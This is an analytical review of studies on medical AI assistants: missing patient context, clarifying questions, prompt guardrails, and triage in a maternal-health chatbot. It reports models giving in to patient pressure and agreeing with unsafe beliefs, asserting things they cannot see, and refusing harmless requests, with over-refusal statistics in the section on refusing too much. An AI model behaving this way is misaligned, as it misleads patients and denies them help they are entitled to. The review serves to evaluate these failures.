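Some facts change from minute to minute and never enter a record. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied such facts with 73 patients (average age 72.5) having Mohs surgery, which removes skin cancer layer by layer. While they waited for the surgeon to close their wound, the patients practised a 14-step dressing routine on a mock one. They wore a smartwatch and could talk to a voice assistant that a medically trained researcher was operating.

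Fifty-seven of the patients asked 171 questions, 11 of which they resolved themselves. Of the remaining 160, 67 (41.9%) depended on a fact about the patient's situation that the written procedure could not provide. The missing fact was the physical state of the wound or dressing in 45 questions, an object or feature of the room in 21, and something the patient had already done in 5, with some overlap. For example, patients asked "Is this the tape?" or whether a piece of dressing was the right size. The first question can be answered by looking at the object, but the second also requires a rule about size.

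Bali and colleagues then asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all 171 questions with three different amounts of context. The researchers supplied the documents themselves, so the condition with the most context resembles a search that always finds the right text.

| What the model received | Mean error across seven models |
|---|---|
| Instructions and the conversation so far | 68% |
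| The same, plus the full 14-step procedure | 63% |
| The same, plus a four-page aftercare handout | 55% |

An answer counted as an error if it gave wrong advice, treated something unseen as known, introduced a later step too early, failed to address the question, or ignored something already established. Even with the richest context, the best model made errors in 39% of its answers. Wrong advice was the most common error for six of the seven models. Treating something unseen as known and introducing steps too early together accounted for roughly a third of the errors. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the human consensus on about 84% of a sample.

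Giving a model the full procedure also sometimes led it to introduce later steps too early. Bali and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without the procedure, and checked by hand the pairs where the judge had flagged a change in timing. In 35 pairs, the model introduced a later step too early only when it had the procedure, compared with 7 pairs where it did so only without it. One patient who was washing their hands asked, "Do I do it?" With only the conversation, GPT-4o told the patient to wash thoroughly. With the procedure, it also told them to put the supplies on the counter next, although nothing showed that they had finished washing.

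The 35 cases are about 3% of the 1,197 pairs, and hearing the next step early is often harmless. The cause of the error is still worrying, because the procedure specified what should come next but not how far the patient had got. In a task where timing matters more, such as preparing an injection, the same error could hurt someone.

Next, the researchers added explicit instructions not to assume anything unseen, to offer a description or a question instead, and not to move on early. Mean error was then 47.5%, and the best combination of model and context had an error rate of 28.1%. It would be a mistake to read this as a fall from 55% to 47.5%. The 55% covers only the richest context, while the 47.5% is an average over all three. The matching average without the instructions is

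$$\frac{68 + 63 + 55}{3} = 62\%$$

The instructions probably helped, but we can't tell by how much from the fall from 62% to 47.5%, because three newer models had also replaced four of the original seven. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the newer models, still told a patient that a packet it could not see appeared to be Vaseline.

### "Is this the tape?"

An assistant without a camera can't answer this question, but refusing to help would leave the patient holding the object. Bali and colleagues propose choosing among four forms of response based on what the assistant and the patient can each establish.

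| Form | When it fits | Possible reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The assistant knows that the object is the tape | "Yes, that's the tape." | The patient learns nothing about the assistant's limits |
| Describe | The assistant knows what the tape looks like, and the patient can look | "It's white, like cloth, and about an inch wide." | The patient has to judge |
| Ask | The assistant doesn't know which object the patient means, but the patient can read the label | "What does the label say?" | An extra turn in the middle of a task |
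| Say what it cannot know | Neither can tell | "I can't confirm that. Bring it to your next visit." | The patient is left to decide alone |

The proposal comes from reference answers that two researchers, one of them a medical professional, wrote using only the text the models had. Although they could not see the patient, they asked for clarification in only 4 of the 171 answers, which suggests they usually found another approach more useful. They used an identifying description in 36 answers and a test the patient could apply, such as whether the dressing completely covers the wound, in 5.

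A description helps only if the patient can use it, and someone with poor eyesight and one hand on a dressing may not be able to. The researchers have not tested the four forms with patients. The last form needs more care when the problem is urgent. "Bring it to your next visit" is fine for a roll of tape but not for blurred vision in pregnancy.

### Facts the patient could supply

Missing details about a patient can make a model's answers much worse. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a version of the model Qwen3 answered multiple-choice questions about patients without being allowed to ask anything. It scored 0.69 with limited information and 0.91 with full information. The score with limited information is high partly because a model can often guess from the options.

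Asking follow-up questions can recover some of this loss. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that a system that generates such questions for each case made about 48% fewer diagnostic errors than when a model answered the same kind of incomplete case immediately. Handler and colleagues found that other models usually don't ask when a vague question looks harmless, and messages to Jha and colleagues' maternal-health assistant are often vague.

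The omission matters more when the assistant can also act. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents that book appointments and manage prescriptions for simulated patients. The agents often carried out administrative requests without any clinical screening. Booking the appointment a patient asked for can still cause harm if a screening question would have shown that the patient needed to be seen that day.

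HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that Ren used, scores this behaviour directly. GPT-4.1 grades a model's next reply in each of 5,000 conversations against the doctors' criteria (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning*). One of the benchmark's seven themes is context seeking, and one of the five qualities that the criteria measure is context awareness, which includes noticing that an important detail is missing. The conversation ends with the graded reply, so a model can earn points for a good question without showing that it would use the patient's answer well.

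Published scores for recent models mostly combine context seeking with everything else. On HealthBench Professional, a harder successor from 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and replies written by doctors scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for health professionals, ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports specifically on context seeking. A panel of doctors found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek necessary context less often than older models or other doctors did in their written replies. OpenAI gives no rate for this failure, and it was assessing its own product.

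*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI search summaries on HealthBench questions. The summaries earned 35.2% of the available points on the context-seeking theme, against 62.0% on emergency referrals. Of the 335 context-seeking summaries that the researchers could check for inaccurate or harmful content, 14.3% contained some. The HealthBench scores cover accuracy and completeness, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a summary failed to ask a question.

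Developers can train or prompt models to ask for missing details about the patient. Zhou and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial health queries, many with details missing, and had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers before training on them. A typical criticism was that the answer should have asked about current medicines. After this training and additional training on a stronger model's answers, Qwen3-32B's overall HealthBench score rose by 17.7 points to 63.8%, with especially large gains in context awareness. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that instructs models to identify missing information that could materially change the answer and to ask focused questions when needed. All four models tested scored higher on HealthBench Professional with this prompt. But benchmarks that give points for seeking context favour models that ask more, and their scores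 don't account for the patient's time and patience.

### The cost of asking

Asking a question can delay care, so a useful test is whether the possible replies would lead to different advice. If the woman has already mentioned her pregnancy, the severe headache and the blurred vision, no reply should change the advice, and the assistant should tell her to call the maternity unit before it asks anything. If she has mentioned only a headache, asking whether she is pregnant is well worth one extra turn.

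Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, measured how well models judge when to ask for more information. They presented each of 50 synthetic cases with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its evidence, for a total of 200 situations. A model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician, and it was not told how much evidence was hidden. With all the evidence available, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Some of those requests were reasonable, since a complete case in this dataset may still lack a test that a doctor would order.

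Yang and Wu also compared Qwen with a version of itself that could only diagnose or abstain. When Qwen could also ask or defer, it avoided 14 of that version's 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 correct ones. Some of the lost diagnoses are an artefact of the test. In 25 situations, Qwen asked for more information when there was nothing left to reveal, and the test stopped there. A real patient would have said "that's all I know", and the model could have carried on. More seriously, the overall rate of wrong diagnoses changed by only one percentage point, so new mistakes replaced most of the ones Qwen avoided.

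Qwen was not clearly good at choosing its questions either. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the fact it had asked for, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen fact. Those diagnoses were correct 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. These differences are uncertain because there were only 105 comparisons, but they suggest that answering a model's question may make it more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate.

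Benchmarks could discourage unnecessary questions by scoring a model's questions more carefully. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would have graders decide in advance which questions are essential and which are merely useful. A model that asks all the essential questions but prioritises them badly gets 3 out of 5, and one that misses an essential question gets at most 2. Models still get credit for good questions that the patient can't answer.

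The assistant can often avoid asking a follow-up question by putting the condition into its advice: "If you are pregnant or might be, call your maternity unit now." This works even in a search summary, where the reader may never reply. It works less well with many conditions, because a patient can miss the one that applies in a list of ten, so the assistant still has to work out which missing facts could make its advice dangerous.

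Clarifying questions may also make people read the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of general tasks, users who had been asked clarifying questions spent less time checking the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave a mistake in place if it concerned something the model had asked about. If patients behave the same way, a woman who has just told an assistant that she is pregnant may assume that its advice takes the pregnancy into account, even when it doesn't.

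## Can instructions in the prompt make up for missing evidence?

The easiest remedy for missing evidence is to add a prompt guardrail, a written instruction meant to prevent unsafe answers. Developers write it once, and the system sends it to the model with every question. The table lists five common kinds and the likely effect of each when the pregnant woman mentions her pregnancy, severe headache and blurred vision, but the search returns only the self-care list.

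| Instruction | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the evidence | "Answer only from the passages below." | The model recommends rest and paracetamol |
| Admit insufficient evidence | "If the passages don't answer the question, say so." | It helps only if the model notices the gap |
| Give no doses | "Never state the dose of a medicine." | None, because the dose is not the danger |
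| Doubt implausible claims | "Question claims that conflict with basic medical knowledge." | None, because the list is accurate |
| Refer urgent symptoms | "Send users with possible emergencies to urgent care." | It helps if the model knows what these symptoms can mean in pregnancy |

The ban on doses is more useful in other cases. For example, it would have stopped GPT-4o from presenting 400 mg as the safest amount of Advil. But it would also make an assistant nearly useless to a midwife who needs the dose of magnesium sulfate.

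Real prompts often combine several of these instructions. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes one that limits the model to the retrieved excerpts, gives it a set phrase to use when the evidence is insufficient, and requires a disclaimer that the answer is not medical advice. By contrast, *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a prompt for yes/no medical questions that tells the model to combine the passages with its own medical knowledge.

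### Two patients with the same prompt

There is a limit to what any of these instructions can do. Suppose a man with a mild headache after a long day at a screen and a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant with a severe one both type "What can I take for a headache?" The search returns the self-care list for both. The argument then has five premises:

1. A model's reply depends only on its parameters, its context and chance.
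2. The two patients have sent the same question, and the search has returned the same passages.
3. The developer wrote the instructions before either patient asked, so these are also the same.
4. The model therefore has nothing by which to tell the patients apart, and any given reply is equally likely for both.
5. The man needs self-care advice, and the woman needs her maternity unit.

It follows that no instruction can make the model reliably give each patient the advice meant for that patient. Let *M* be the set of replies that are acceptable for the man and *W* the set that are acceptable for the woman. If no reply is in both sets, then

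$$P(M) + P(W) \le 1$$

If no reply is right for both patients, an instruction that made the reply right for the pregnant woman 90% of the time would make it right for the man at most 10% of the time. If some replies are acceptable for both, an instruction can make them more likely by raising $P(M \cap W)$. Examples are "Rest and paracetamol usually help, but if you are pregnant, call your maternity unit now" and "Are you pregnant?" An instruction can therefore change the kind of reply, but it can't supply the missing fact of whether the patient is pregnant.

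The limit applies to a single reply. The second premise no longer holds if the assistant asks about pregnancy and both patients answer, because their contexts then differ. It also fails if the assistant can read their medical records.

A similar argument applies to facts about a drug. Suppose nothing in the context or the model's parameters indicates whether the kidneys or the liver clear melvoxtan, the invented heart drug. The model's reply about a patient with kidney disease would be the same whichever organ clears the drug. An instruction could improve the reply by making the model include a statement that this information is missing, but the doctor would still need the information.

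### Knowledge from training

The first premise allows an exception, because a model's parameters may contain information that the passages lack. If the woman mentions her pregnancy and both symptoms, a model that has learned about pre-eclampsia has enough information to send her to the maternity unit. An instruction to consider urgent causes can prompt it to use that information. Even the conditional reply that suits both patients depends on training, since the model must have learned that pregnancy matters in order to mention it.

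In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o filled more than half of the gaps in its passages, which is often enough to be useful. A model that perfectly obeyed the instruction to "use only the evidence" would have filled none of them. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies* presents this restriction as an advantage because it is meant to keep the model's own knowledge out of the answer, but it would also keep out the pre-eclampsia warning.

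Models don't always follow such an instruction, though. GPT-4o was given one and still usually contradicted Zhang and colleagues' incorrect documents. A developer can't rely on the instruction to prevent false additions, or on the model to disregard it when a patient's safety requires that.

Permission to add knowledge brings back the false statements that retrieval was supposed to reduce, especially with small models such as Llama-3.1-8B. A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *m* be the chance that the passages lack the decisive qualifier, *k* the chance that a model free to use its own knowledge then supplies it, and *f* the chance that this freedom adds a harmful falsehood. If the alternative is a model that strictly follows the passages, and both errors are equally harmful, freedom is safer when

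$$mk > f$$

If *m* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.6, letting the model add its own knowledge is safer unless this adds a harmful falsehood to more than 18% of answers. Nobody has measured all three quantities for one assistant, but the inequality suggests that the right instruction depends on the model and the subject. A strong model can probably supply the warning signs of pre-eclampsia from its training, so *k* is high. For a drug approved after its training ended, *k* is close to zero, so telling the model to abstain makes more sense.

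A developer could also let the model use its own knowledge to add reasons to seek care, but require a retrieved passage to support any drug or dose. A false warning can cause worry and an unnecessary appointment, but it is usually less dangerous than an invented dose. The studies described here did not test this approach.

The model could also list what is missing before it answers. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to compare the retrieved information with what the question requires and name the three most critical gaps. For the pregnant woman, "causes of severe headache in pregnancy" should be one of them. A system could then search for that phrase. This method still relies on training, because a model that hasn't learned that pregnancy matters is unlikely to list it.

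Restricting the model to supplied facts works better when someone has made sure those facts are complete. The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the model every number its short report should mention and instructs it to add nothing else. A filter then rejects any number it can't trace to the prompt. According to the paper, this limits fabrication "but not misinterpretation".

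### Telling the model to be sceptical

Mo and colleagues tested whether instructions can make a model use its own knowledge to challenge bad evidence. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions about whether a treatment works better than an alternative. Each question comes with an average of about two randomised trials, which experts considered sufficient to answer it. The researchers replaced the treatment in the question and the trial reports with four kinds of substitute. They dropped three items because the model making the replacements refused to write them.

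| Substitute | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | blirbex | 203 |
| Unrelated medical treatment | insulin | 203 |
| Everyday object | SIM card | 203 |
| Poison or illegal drug | mustard gas | 200 |

Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small model with medical training, answered the resulting 809 items under four prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second added the trials. The third also instructed the model to be sceptical, to question whether claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence was weak, contradictory or implausible. The fourth replaced that instruction with an expert persona, an experienced clinician who writes systematic reviews. In the multiple-choice version, the options were that the treatment led to a higher outcome, a lower outcome or no difference, or that its effect was uncertain.

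The models chose "uncertain" for the substitutes more often without the trials than with them, so they had some relevant knowledge. Once they had the trials, they treated the substitutes much like real treatments. The expert persona made no difference. The sceptical instruction produced more "uncertain" answers, but for every model the rate of these answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the original treatments. The instruction seems to have made the models more hesitant overall without making them much better at recognising absurd evidence.

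Some of the models' reasoning shows how they accommodated the substitutes. For a trial of when to start HIV treatment, one model planned to subtract the standard group's result from the "ladder" group's. Another model decided that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. The models rarely objected explicitly, although one questioned an article that included cocaine in an HIV regimen.

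Mo and colleagues also had two small models answer from their own knowledge first, then showed them those answers with the trials. In a separate test, another model flagged implausible evidence for them. Both methods slightly increased uncertainty, but the small models still tended to accept the trials.

The task may exaggerate the danger. The questions were about what the supplied studies showed, so a model that reported the ladder group's result was partly following the prompt. The definition of "uncertain" also covered weak or missing evidence, not evidence about an impossible treatment. A model that identified the treatment as impossible therefore had no fully suitable answer option, although it could have pointed out the problem in its explanation.

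More importantly for the pregnant woman, this evidence was false rather than incomplete. Telling the model to be sceptical would probably help her even less, because the self-care list is true and comes from a reliable source. A model that looks for implausible claims will find nothing wrong with it.

A warning had a larger effect when the false detail was in the user's question. Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to several models, first without guidance, then with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. On average, the models elaborated on the invented detail 66% of the time without the warning and 44% with it, according to Medical Economics (2025).

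Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a senior researcher as saying that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third. This is still a large improvement for one sentence. Perhaps an isolated made-up term is easier to doubt than a term embedded in a coherent trial report, but the two studies used different models and measures, so we can't tell by comparing them. In both studies, the models still made many errors after the warning.

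### Instructions that help the model use what it has

Instructions are more promising when the model has the information or knowledge it needs but might not use it. Four models improved on HealthBench Professional with one such prompt, the context-and-premise prompt written by the developers of the medical model KMed-31B. It tells the model to ask about missing information, give useful guidance where possible, and state its assumptions. It also tells the model not to invent facts about the patient and to "retain essential qualifications even when asked to be brief".

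This prompt suits the case of the two patients because a question or an explicit assumption can be acceptable for both. All four models also improved after a length adjustment that deducts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. The adjustment matters because longer answers tend to meet more of the doctors' criteria, so such a prompt might raise scores just by making answers longer. However, the prompt was evaluated in a side test that did not involve retrieved passages or count how often a model omitted a decisive qualifier.

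*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions together with retrieved passages. Its clinical team wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, in the voice of the patient or parent. The second case in each pair changes as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct, for instance by adding a risk factor or making a symptom more severe. The two descriptions are so similar that an ordinary search returns nearly the same passages for both. Unlike the two people with headaches, these patients have given different information, so a model can tell them apart if it uses those details.

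The researchers instructed the model to reach a diagnosis from the case before consulting the passages. It could overrule the passages if they conflicted with its reasoning, and it had to check that the diagnosis explained all the main findings. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The last column is the share of correctly diagnosed first cases for which the model then got the second case wrong.

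| Set-up | First case correct | Both cases correct | Failed the second after getting the first right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages | 77.4% | 46.5% | 39.9% |
| Five passages | 71.4% | 43.3% | 39.4% |
| Five passages and the instructions | 75.1% | 46.5% | 38.0% |
| Instructions and extra searches for missing details | 77.0% | 49.3% | 35.9% |

With five passages, the instructions raised the number of pairs with both diagnoses correct from 94 to 101. Adewuyi and colleagues attribute this partly to the model correcting second cases it had previously got wrong. But the number of pairs in which it got only the first case right also rose, from 61 to 62. The net gain came from better diagnosis overall, and there is little sign that the model got better at spotting the detail that changed.

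The gain looks even smaller against the first row, where GPT-4o also got 101 pairs right with two passages and no special instructions. Adding three passages made its answers worse, and the instructions roughly offset that loss. They are useful to a developer who supplies many passages, but that developer could supply fewer instead.

The team also instructed the model to state its conclusion decisively, because they had classed 8.8% of earlier failures as overthinking. That may help on a benchmark where every case has enough information for a diagnosis, but in an assistant with incomplete evidence, it would discourage asking for more information or abstaining. Developers should therefore be careful about copying a successful prompt from a diagnostic test into a service for patients.

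Instructions also left many errors when the missing fact was about the patient's surroundings, as in Bali and colleagues' test with wound dressings.

### Warnings that come with permission

A model instructed to warn patients can include the right caution and still give dangerous advice. It might write, "A severe headache in pregnancy can be serious, but if paracetamol worked last time, you can take it and see how you feel tomorrow." A check that looks only for a warning would pass this reply, although it tells the woman that she can wait.

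*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) found many answers of this kind when simulated patients pressed models to agree with unsafe beliefs. Each of the 600 conversations has five patient messages. The first states the belief, the next three appeal in turn to personal experience, friends and family, and articles or videos, and the last demands agreement. Twenty models answered each conversation under four prompts, and Qwen3-32B judged all 240,000 replies. A reply that included a caution but still supported the unsafe belief counted as unsafe agreement.

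The simplest prompt described the model as an independent medical thinker who values safety. A second version named this thinker Andrew. The other two added an instruction to resist the patient's pressure.

| Prompt | Unsafe agreement | Clearly safe | Ambiguous | Conversations with any unsafe agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 58.0% | 25.4% | 16.6% | 92.9% |
| Named persona | 57.3% | 23.8% | 18.9% | 94.2% |
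| Simple, with instruction | 43.9% | 34.7% | 21.5% | 77.8% |
| Persona, with instruction | 42.8% | 33.1% | 24.1% | 82.5% |

The persona alone barely changed the rate of unsafe agreement, much like the expert persona in MedCounterFact. The explicit instruction helped more, reducing unsafe agreement by 14 percentage points with the simple prompt. About a third of that reduction was matched by a rise in ambiguous replies, most of which did not clearly reject the unsafe belief.

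Only 5.9% of replies to the first message were unsafe, but 58.5% were unsafe after the patient appealed to personal experience, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain paracetamol, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice for three turns despite the pressure, then agreed with the patient in the last two, even though its prompt included the persona and the instruction. GPT-5.4 Mini did much better than most models, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its replies across all four prompts.

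These conversations involved user pressure without retrieved passages, so the rates don't apply directly to a retrieval-augmented assistant. The patients in the test also never stopped pressing. The pattern is still relevant because an article that a patient cites can influence a model much as a retrieved passage can.

The wording of the successful instruction would be risky in a real service because it told models to "ignore additional comments, opinions, or corrections that the user makes" about the medical question. If the woman with the headache added in her second message that she was pregnant, a model that followed this literally would ignore the fact that should decide its answer. A safer version would tell the model to resist pressure to agree but take account of new facts about the patient.

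### Refusing too much

Instructions to be cautious can also make an assistant decline questions that it could answer safely, a problem called over-refusal. The risk is greatest with the instruction to "say when the evidence is insufficient", because retrieval rarely finds everything an answer needs. A model that required complete evidence would decline nearly every question. A useful instruction has to distinguish missing details that don't affect the advice from missing qualifiers that would change it, and models have difficulty making that distinction.

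Without such an instruction, models seldom refuse ordinary medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) counted replies in nine languages that declined to answer and provided nothing substantive. Overall, these made up 0.44% of replies from GPT-4o, 0.06% from GPT-5.4 and none from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o refused more often in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%), so service can be worse for some patients than the average suggests. These counts exclude vague replies that avoid the question without openly declining to answer.

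Refusals can be more common when the model has to act. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that helps patients. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not consistently better at rejecting harmful ones, so a general increase in caution is a poor substitute for recognising which instructions are dangerous.

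Retrieval can also make models refuse more harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that this could happen when they mixed harmful text into the context for medical, chemical and general questions. A nurse who asks how to treat an overdose might get a refusal because the search returned a passage on how people misuse the drug. The effect depended on the model, how much harmful text there was and where it appeared.

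A model can be too cautious with a clinician even when it answers the question. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests models that check treatment recommendations for a molecular tumour board, a group of specialists who choose cancer treatments using a tumour's genetic changes. Some recommendations have partial support and need a specialist's review. If a model labels one of these "unsupported", the board may discard a reasonable option. The benchmark also counts the label "supported" as over-refusal in these cases, which is confusing because that error omits a caution the board needs.

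A doctor who reads "insufficient evidence" can open the guideline or ask a colleague, but a patient may conclude that there is nothing more to do. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines how users and professionals experience refusals in mental health conversations, warns that a refusal can add to distress and make it harder to get care. For patients, a prompt that tells the model to abstain should therefore also tell it to say where to get help and how soon.

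## Can the system still escalate once it has begun to answer?

With a prompt guardrail, a single model both assesses the danger in a message and writes the reply. Triage takes over part of that work by sorting messages by urgency before any answer is written. Jha and colleagues use both in their Indian maternal-health assistant. Triage answers clear emergencies with a fixed reply, and the answering model can still escalate the remaining messages. This generation-stage escalation matters most when triage has missed an emergency, and it depends partly on what the search has retrieved.

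### From message to reply

The system first works out whether a message concerns a pregnant woman, a woman who has given birth or a newborn. It uses details the platform already holds, such as the week of pregnancy, and otherwise looks for phrases such as "trimester" or "since delivery". If it finds no clue, it assumes the woman is pregnant. This default helps a woman who types only "bad headache and blurry vision, what can I take?", because the rules for pregnancy still apply.

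Written rules then check for danger signs. One published pattern flags an emergency if a message contains "severe headache" followed anywhere by "vision". Others cover heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain, suicidal thoughts and domestic violence, and a second set covers problems that need same-day care, such as an infected wound. The woman wrote "bad" instead of "severe", so the headache pattern would miss her message.

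If no rule matches, a small embedding model compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. The system classifies the message as an emergency if the similarity is at least 0.50, and as needing same-day care if it is between 0.30 and 0.50. No language model judges the urgency at this point, so triage is fast and its mistakes are predictable.

Messages that trigger either level get a reply that experts wrote in advance. The medical emergency reply tells the user to seek care immediately and says that the chatbot can't give emergency advice. For all other messages, the system runs a search and gives GPT-4-Turbo the question with seven passages.

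The prompt requires GPT-4-Turbo to write a label before its answer. The label is either one of three kinds of emergency, same-day care, or "pass". A program reads the first line and, if the label is anything other than "pass", discards the draft and sends an expert-written reply instead. The prompt lists ten signs, such as vision changes, that call for an emergency label whether they appear in the question or in the passages.

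GPT-4-Turbo can escalate only in its first line, because it writes from beginning to end and has to choose a label before it drafts the rest of the reply. If its third paragraph described pre-eclampsia, the program would not detect it. Putting the label last might help, as might using a model that reasons before it replies, but the team did not report testing either.

### The same symptom at different stages

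In Jha and colleagues' rules, the urgency of some symptoms depends on the stage. Severe headache with vision changes drops from a crisis to a same-day problem after birth, which is debatable because pre-eclampsia can also begin then. A fever of 102°F (38.9°C) is a same-day problem for the mother but a crisis for a baby in its first weeks.

Rules like these depend on the system guessing the stage correctly. The phrase "C-section" is one of the published clues that a woman has given birth. Suppose a pregnant woman writes, "I had a C-section with my first. Now I have a severe headache and my vision is blurry." If the platform doesn't hold her due date, the system would probably treat her as having recently given birth and advise same-day care, instead of giving the emergency reply she would have got if she hadn't mentioned the C-section.

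Another rule prevents false alarms from messages such as "no heavy bleeding". It cancels a match if "no", "not" or a similar word appears in the 50 characters before it. As described, the rule would also cancel the match in "I could not sleep because of a severe headache and blurred vision". The similarity check might still catch that message.

The two layers can also disagree. One published pattern puts "baby not moving" under same-day care, while GPT-4-Turbo's prompt lists absent fetal movement as an emergency. The same-day rule fires first and ends the process, so the model cannot raise the level. The model can escalate only messages that triage has passed on to it.

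### What the benchmark counted

To test the routing, the project's partners wrote 150 patient profiles and labelled each with the right level of urgency. Jha and colleagues turned the profiles into questions that imitate how patients write. The table combines their published counts and percentages.

| Correct level | Questions | Escalated | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care now | 45 | 43 (95.6%) | 2 |
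| Care the same day | 45 | 35 (77.8%) | 10 |
| Neither | 60 | 9 (15.0%) | 51 |

If both urgent levels count as emergencies, the system caught 78 of 90 (86.7%). Only 45 cases were immediate, so the true detection rate for those could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. The test seems to have counted any escalation as a success, so a woman who needed an ambulance but was told to see someone that day would count as caught.

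A question counted as escalated if either triage or the answering model escalated it. The results don't separate the two, so triage may have caught all 78, or the model may have caught a fair number that triage missed. By this definition, neither escalated the 12 missed cases. But the discussion of the results treats the figures as a measure of the simple triage step and describes the missed cases as questions passed on to the model. If that reading is right, the figures don't include escalation by the answering model.

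A separate breakdown by language reports accuracies of 89.4% for English, 90.7% for Hindi and 86.2% for Assamese. The counts in the table give an overall accuracy of 86.0%, which is lower than all three. An average can't be lower than all its parts, so the breakdown must come from a different run or a different set of questions.

### Four alarms in 781 messages

The team also ran the system on the 781 real questions. Seventeen triggered a fixed reply, and three maternal-health experts reviewed those 17. Four were emergency replies, and the experts agreed with all four. The other 13 refused a question as outside the service's scope, and two of those refusals were wrong. One refused a question about nutrition, and the other refused a vague description of pain that the experts considered a potential crisis.

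Jha and colleagues report this as "0 false negatives" for emergency escalation, but nobody reviewed the routing of the other 764 messages for emergencies that did not trigger an alarm. The system raised four alarms. If 2% of the 781 messages were emergencies (about 16), it missed about 12 of them, but if only 0.5% were (about 4), it may have caught them all.

The benchmark's false-alarm rate didn't carry over to the real messages. At the benchmark's rate of 15%, the system would have raised more than 100 false alarms, but the experts found none. The 60 harmless questions in the benchmark were probably closer to emergencies than an ordinary question about iron-rich food is.

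### What triage added to the answers

Gemini Pro then graded the replies of four versions of the assistant to the same 781 questions, from 1 (best) to 3.

| Criterion | Retrieval | Retrieval and triage | No retrieval | No retrieval, with triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Flagging emergencies | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Completeness | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
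| Admitting uncertainty | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| Replying in the user's language | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.83 |

Retrieval alone did not make the answers more correct. The version with both retrieval and triage scored best on correctness and emergency flagging but worst on completeness.

It is tempting to credit triage with the improvement from 1.57 to 1.39, as Jha and colleagues do. But in the final system, triage changed at most 17 of the 781 replies. Each could improve by at most two points, so the largest change that those replies could make to an average is

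$$\frac{17 \times 2}{781} \approx 0.04$$

Correctness improved by 0.18, more than four times that limit, and emergency flagging improved by 0.10. Either the triage used in this comparison sent many more messages to fixed replies than the final version did, or the versions differed in some other way, such as their prompts. The scores support the best version as a whole, but they can't show that routing a handful of emergencies improved it.

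The "Retrieval" column comes closest to testing escalation at the generation stage, because every message went straight to the search and the answering model. This version scored slightly worse on flagging emergencies than the version with triage. But the score is an average over hundreds of mostly harmless questions, so we can't calculate from it how many emergencies were missed, and the value of the second layer on its own is still unknown.

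The experts had written the fixed replies only in English, a problem that showed up in the language scores. A woman who wrote in Assamese about heavy bleeding could get her most important instruction in a language she may not read. The team planned to translate the replies.

Three medical professionals also reviewed 59 ordinary answers from versions with and without retrieval. None had a serious safety problem, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.1%. If about half of the answers came from the retrieval system, the upper limit for that system would be about 11%. "Serious" meant an average rating of at least 2.5 out of 3, so an answer that one reviewer gave the worst rating could fall short of "serious" if a colleague rated it less severely.

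Two answers had serious errors of correctness, and both questions lacked important details. In one, the assistant said slow fetal growth could be normal without stressing that a clinician should assess it. In the other, it gave reassurance that held only for a certain week of pregnancy, but the woman had not said how far along she was. The reviewers did not think either question called for an emergency referral.

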